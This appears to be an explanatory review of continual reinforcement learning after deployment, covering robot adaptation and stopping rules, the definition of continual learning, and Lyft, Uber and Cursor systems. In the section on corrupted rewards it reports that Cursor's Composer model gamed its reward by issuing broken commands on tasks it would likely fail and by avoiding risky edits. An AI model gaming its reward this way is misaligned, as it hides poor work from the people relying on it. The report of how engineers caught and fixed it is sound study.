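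In the hardest noisy settings, the main problem was instability in the critic, which learns partly from its own estimates, rather than loss of plasticity. If a robot fails to adapt, an engineer should therefore check the critic before resetting the network, especially since a full reset also erases what the policy has learned. *AltNet* describes an earlier method that limits this loss by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time.

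### Why slower learning prevents neither problem

Lowering the learning rate delays forgetting but does not prevent it. In the earlier one-weight example, ten updates with a learning rate of 0.1 reduced the new loss to 0.05 and raised the old loss to 3.19. With a rate of 0.01, the same result takes about 110 updates. The old loss is 3.19 when the new loss reaches 0.05, whatever the rate, because both depend only on w. A low rate preserves the old behaviour only if training stops early, before the policy has fully learned the new behaviour.

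A low learning rate doesn't preserve plasticity either. In the image tasks of Dohare and colleagues, ordinary training lost plasticity at every learning rate they report. At some rates, performance was good on the first tasks and then much worse, while at others it improved for a while before declining. A dormant unit has a gradient of zero, so its weights don't change at any learning rate.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to a fall in the effective learning rate, which happens when the weights grow and each update changes them by a smaller proportion. The paper reports that preventing an excessive fall reduces the loss of plasticity, and that raising the rate again can restore much of the network's ability to learn new features. But a higher rate also brings back the noise and faster forgetting that a low rate was meant to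 avoid, so a robot that has to relearn needs replay or another safeguard for its old behaviour while the rate is high.

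## Adapting, stopping and checking after deployment

A robot that adapts by itself needs a detector, a training method and a stopping rule that all run without an engineer. Domberg and Schildbach presented such a system in March 2026 and tested it on two simulated robots and a real model car. Their system stops training once the policy has settled, whereas Behdin and colleagues argue that a policy should keep learning as long as it receives rewards.

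### From alarm to fine-tuning

The system starts with a fully trained DreamerV3 agent. While the policy works, the system tracks the two prediction residuals described earlier, one averaged over all observed variables and one for the reward. The model car takes 20 readings a second, so each 15-step residual is complete 0.75 seconds after the prediction. The detector comes from their earlier paper, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), which traces the use of prediction errors in changing environments back to 2006.

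The system computes a rolling mean and standard deviation for each residual, and raises an alarm when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean. A rolling baseline can hide slow changes because it moves with them. Suppose wear makes a residual rise by s per step, and the baseline covers the last w steps. The latest value is then sw/2 above the mean, and the rise alone gives the window a standard deviation of sw/√12. This puts the latest value about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, however fast the residual rises. Without noise, a steady rise never reaches the alarm threshold of three. Domberg and Schildbach intend their method for gradual changes too, but they tested only abrupt ones. The fixed baseline suggested earlier would avoid this problem.

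After an alarm, the robot keeps working while DreamerV3's ordinary training resumes, using only experience from after the alarm. Domberg and Schildbach explain that a car trained on old experience of good grip might keep cornering too fast after losing it. They assume that anything in the robot's surroundings may change, so they don't try to preserve old skills. For changes that engineers can foresee or that recur, they recommend training on all the conditions together.

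### Signs that learning has levelled off

To decide when to stop, the system monitors the reward, the two residuals and three internal measures of training:

- Dynamics loss measures how badly the world model predicts the next internal state. On thick carpet it would start high and fall as the model learned how far the robot now moves.
- Advantage magnitude measures how much better the chosen actions turn out than the critic expected. If the critic expects −40 and the side passage returns −30, the advantage is 10. It shrinks as the critic learns to expect −30.
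- Value loss measures the error in the critic's estimates of long-term reward under the current policy.

A single measure can mislead. The policy trains inside the world model, so it can settle on the best behaviour for a model that is still wrong. The world model can also seem accurate until the policy reaches an unfamiliar part of the building. The system therefore checks whether its measures stay steady over time, and doesn't stop just because one reaches a target once.

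Domberg and Schildbach give no numerical limits for "steady", so another team would have to choose its own. Suppose the corridor robot's returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a stopping rule compares the average of the last 50 trips with that of the 50 before. The difference has a standard error of 2 points. If the rule counts returns as steady when the difference is below two standard errors, or 4 points, it will usually stop adaptation while the robot is still improving by 0.05 points per trip, because the averages differ by only 2.5 points. Another 200 trips at that rate would have raised the return by 10 points.

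### Four changes on three robots

| Robot | Change | Runs | Time until behaviour was stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, simulated | One random joint's gear ratio halved | 10 | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) |
| ANYmal, simulated | Right hind leg's motors limited to a third of their speed | 9, plus a failed run | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
| Model car | Moved from simulation to a real track | 1 | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |
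| Model car | Socks on the rear wheels | 1 | Within about 10,000 steps |

The Walker is a two-dimensional figure that has to stay upright and walk forward. After the damage at step 5,000, it repeatedly lost its balance. Fine-tuning restored most of its reward, though it still tripped occasionally. The observation residual stayed variable because the effect of the damage on the walk ranged from very slight to crippling, depending on the joint.

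Domberg and Schildbach trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, for 25 million steps to walk at a given speed in a given direction, then weakened one leg at step 9,000 of the test. The robot tripped and sometimes fell before it found a stable gait. All nine runs finished fine-tuning within 17,000 steps of the damage. During fine-tuning, the dynamics loss dropped below its original level while the value loss was still high, so a rule based on dynamics loss alone could have stopped fine-tuning too early.

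The measures never settled in the failed run, which clearly distinguished it from the successful runs and so supports the stopping rule. It is weaker evidence of how often adaptation fails. If these were all the runs, one failure in ten would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The car was rewarded for forward speed and penalised for hitting the track boundary. After 10 million steps in simulation, it drove jerkily on the real track and crashed. Fine-tuning first stabilised its driving, then mainly taught it to go faster. About 30,000 steps after the move to the real track, the advantage magnitude began to rise slightly again as the car tried tighter corners and smoother steering. A rule that treated the earlier decline as the end of learning would have stopped before this. Fine-tuning ended after about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, when the reward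 was close to its level in simulation. The dynamics loss and the observation residual were still higher than in simulation, so a rule that required every measure to return to its old value would never have ended the fine-tuning.

The sock test followed immediately, and the car learned to drive slightly slower. Because this adaptation took 10,000 steps and the earlier one 40,000, Domberg and Schildbach suggest that adaptation time is proportional to the size of the change. They see no fundamental reason why the method couldn't handle any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. Two changes to one car are too few to establish that the relationship is proportional, and the failed ANYmal run shows that more time does not always help.

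The paper reports neither a false-alarm rate nor a test of retained skills. Independent Gaussian readings would trigger a three-standard-deviation rule about 13 times in the 5,000 steps before the Walker is damaged. Real residuals are correlated, so the true number could be quite different, but a count of alarms in that period would have been informative. A simple test of retained skills would be to take the socks off and measure the car's driving before any further training. Slow driving also works with good grip, so the car might never relearn to drive faster. The experiments didn't test a version that kept its old data, so they don't show what is lost by excluding those data.

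### When adaptation is finished

Even a perfect test for levelling off would not always give the right time to stop. Domberg and Schildbach describe a factory inspection robot with a damaged joint. It may only need to walk to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, so it can stop training as soon as it is able to get there. Further practice could worsen the damage or harm nearby equipment. No mechanic can reach a rover on another planet, so if it gets stuck, it has to keep adapting even if this strains its motors.

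Suppose 60 more training trips would improve the corridor robot's return by 0.5 points per trip, but each training trip adds a 5% risk of a collision, which carries a 50-point penalty. The expected loss from training is 60 × 0.05 × 50 = 150 points, so training is worthwhile only if the robot will then make more than 300 trips in the same conditions. If the workmen will remove the carpet next week, before the robot can make that many trips, it should stop training now.

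The reward could in principle include all such drawbacks, but this is difficult in practice. Domberg and Schildbach therefore recommend task-specific acceptance limits, such as requiring that the robot can keep its balance.

### What "never stop learning" means

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. The case for adapting indefinitely rests on this definition.

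The exact definition starts with a set of fixed policies, called the basis. For a neural network of a given size, each possible setting of the weights is one member. After each new experience, a learning rule selects a member using the agent's whole history. The agent stops learning if there is a possible history after which it behaves like a single member forever. A problem is continual, relative to the basis, if none of the best-performing agents ever stops learning in this sense.

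Suppose workmen keep laying and removing the thick carpet at unpredictable times, and the basis contains only two policies, "always take the corridor" and "always take the side passage". The best agent keeps switching between them, so the problem is continual. Now suppose the basis also includes a policy of rolling a few metres into the corridor, identifying the floor and then choosing a route. If no agent can do better than this fixed policy, the problem is no longer continual, even though the carpet still changes as before.

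Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem has some other basis that makes it non-continual. They argue that the definition is still useful because memory and computing power limit which policies engineers can build.

Under this definition, Domberg and Schildbach's system could also leave a policy unchanged for months and still be a continual learner, as long as new changes in the environment keep triggering training. An agent that retrained only because of false alarms would also qualify, because the definition doesn't require an agent's changes to be improvements.

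Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid world that switches between ten sets of dynamics and rewards. The probability of a switch is 0.001 per step, so each set lasts 1,000 steps on average. One learning agent kept a step size of 0.1, while another gradually reduced its to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. They did not test a fixed policy that could infer which set was active.

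### The argument for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues apply this definition to systems in use. Their argument has four premises:

1. The environment is too large for the agent. No policy that it can represent, or find with the available training, is best in every situation it will meet.
2. The environment keeps changing after release, through wear, new goals, unfamiliar situations and the agent's own actions.
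3. A trustworthy reward signal continues after release. Behdin and colleagues call this "measurable deployment".
4. An agent that keeps learning from this signal can do better than one that settles on a fixed policy.

They conclude that the best agents never stop learning, so the problem is continual and engineers should use methods designed for continual learning. They exempt cases such as checkers, where a program already plays perfectly.

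The conclusion applies a definition about the best possible agents to the methods engineers have now. But a problem may call for endless learning even when current algorithms are bad at it. For example, the performance of Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant collapsed after long training at constant friction. An engineer therefore can't use the definition to predict whether a particular learning agent will outperform a particular fixed policy.

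Behdin and colleagues provide some evidence on this with a simulated pendulum, in which an agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while the joint gradually rusts. The agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, and copies saved every 30,000 steps ran without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learning agent when friction was constant, but with rust the copies got worse while the learning agent kept up. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. The experiment did not include a policy retrained on a schedule, or one trained beforehand on many levels of friction.

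### Lyft and Cursor Tab

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the Lyft system that Behdin and colleagues cite. It estimates V(s), the amount that a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. In simplified form, the update after each match or short idle period is

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the fare, s′ the driver's next place and time, d the length of the trip and α the learning rate. Suppose a driver in Oakland expects to earn $225 and gets a $45 trip to a place where the estimate is $200. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the estimate for Oakland rises by $2. Every few seconds, the system matches waiting riders with drivers to maximise the total of these gains.

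Lyft tested the new method by switching it on and off across whole regions for a month, because two halves of its riders would have shared the same drivers. Most effects took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours. The share of requests without an available driver fell by 13%, and cancellations by riders fell by 3%. The revenue estimate of over $30 million a year comes from Lyft's internal models.

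This is strong evidence that the new system worked better than the old one, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from continual learning. Lyft's existing matching algorithm, used for comparison, did not use the new estimates of future earnings. Updating the same estimates weekly might have produced much of the gain.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward for Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion system: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model learns to make only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can compute the next update.

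If the 28% rise in the acceptance rate is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, even though they saw 21% fewer (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement was that they saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. As with Lyft, the comparison with an older system doesn't separate the effect of frequent updates from the other effects of the new training.

### Testing a policy that keeps changing

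Engineers can test a fixed policy properly, even if it earns less reward. To be 95% confident that the corridor robot collides on fewer than one trip in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trips without a collision. At 20 trips a day this takes 150 days, so they could never finish the test on a policy that changes daily. Simulation is faster, but its results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

Behdin and colleagues repeat that fixed policies degrade too, and recommend monitoring the policy during use, running on-off trials like Lyft's, and keeping a fallback policy ready. They are right that old test results lose value when the environment changes, but a learning policy's results also lose value when the policy itself changes, so their reply does not show that learning is safer.

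A company can test each version before releasing it if the tests are quick. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor does this for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Composer learns from users' reactions, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours, once it passes a set of regression tests. A robot that needs 150 days of driving to establish its collision rate can't follow this schedule.

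Anisimov and colleagues offer a partial answer with their certified region of weights, because one proof covers every version of the policy inside it. They have so far demonstrated this only in small grid worlds. A shield, a separate system that overrides unsafe actions, can protect people from a changing policy. Anisimov and colleagues warn that it may also hide forgetting, because the robot stays safe while its policy deteriorates. Engineers who use a shield should therefore record how often it intervenes.

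### Missing and corrupted rewards

Many robots lose their reward signal when they leave the laboratory. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose performance can be measured with instruments in the factory but which gets only occasional feedback in a home. A failing sensor can also produce a false reward. Behdin and colleagues accept that an agent without any reward has nothing to learn from, so they limit their claim to deployments where reward can be measured.

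A reward that seems reliable before release may become unreliable once the policy starts to exploit it. Composer's training originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

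Cursor's engineers corrected the first fault by counting broken commands as failures. They caught the second by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to spot with real users than in a simulator. Still, people had to notice that a rising reward no longer meant better work. A robot that learns continually needs a similar check on something its reward doesn't measure, such as whether parcels reach the right people.

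### Scheduled retraining

Engineers could also keep the policy fixed between regular retraining sessions. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a matching system at Uber that does the same job as Lyft's but retrains its estimates weekly. Uber's system runs in over 400 cities. In on-off trials, it increased drivers' earnings by 0.52% and reduced riders' cancellations by 2.2%.

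Uber says stability comes first because its decisions affect real people, which makes learning during use difficult. If the estimates become less accurate between training sessions, the system automatically gives them less influence. Uber is also exploring real-time updates. Uber's results aren't directly comparable with Lyft's because the markets and previous algorithms differed. Neither company reports a trial comparing continuous and weekly updates, which would be the most relevant evidence here.

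The best retraining schedule depends on how fast performance declines and how much is lost with each retraining session. Suppose wear lowers the corridor robot's return by another 0.1 points per trip each day, the robot makes 20 trips a day, and each retraining session, including tests, counts as a loss of 100 points. With retraining every T days, the average daily loss is T points from wear plus 100/T from retraining. This total is smallest at T = 10, when it is 20 points a day. With daily retraining, it would be 101. If each session counted as a loss of only 1 point, daily retraining would be best.

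Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, so the agent can't respond to what it has just experienced. This is a good argument against relying on a schedule for abrupt changes. If workmen lay thick carpet at a random time, the robot will take the wrong route for five days on average if it is retrained every ten days, whereas a detector can start retraining the same day.

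The argument is weaker for slow wear. Cursor Tab also gives it limited support. Its updates come from a very short retraining cycle that its engineers set up, so it shows that frequent updates can work, but not that the agent should decide when to make them.

### Harm from exploration

Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement-learning agent must repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and that unconstrained exploration is usually unacceptable in the real world. Mistakes can be more serious for a robot, which may collide with something, than for Cursor Tab, which makes an unwanted suggestion.

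Behdin and colleagues answer general safety concerns by citing research on safe reinforcement learning, including agents that learn to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. That research offers methods to try, but its existence doesn't show that the methods are reliable enough for a robot working around people.

The objection is strongest when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose exploration adds a 0.1% chance per trip of wrecking the corridor robot. If the robot explores for 100 trips and then stops, it has a 90% chance of surviving. If it explores on all 5,000 trips in a year, its chance of surviving is below 1%. Behdin and colleagues themselves warn that long-run average reward is a poor measure for systems that can fail irreversibly.

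However, an agent can keep learning without deliberately trying risky actions. Lyft's estimates improve with ordinary matches, and the corridor robot can learn from ordinary deliveries. But a robot that learns only this way can miss improvements like the cleared corridor. Domberg and Schildbach suggest adding a supervisory controller that predicts the result of each action and blocks those that would lead to an accident. This could make it safer to probe the corridor, but only if the controller's model is still correct. If the robot's brakes have worn out, the controller may also misjudge the robot's stopping distance.
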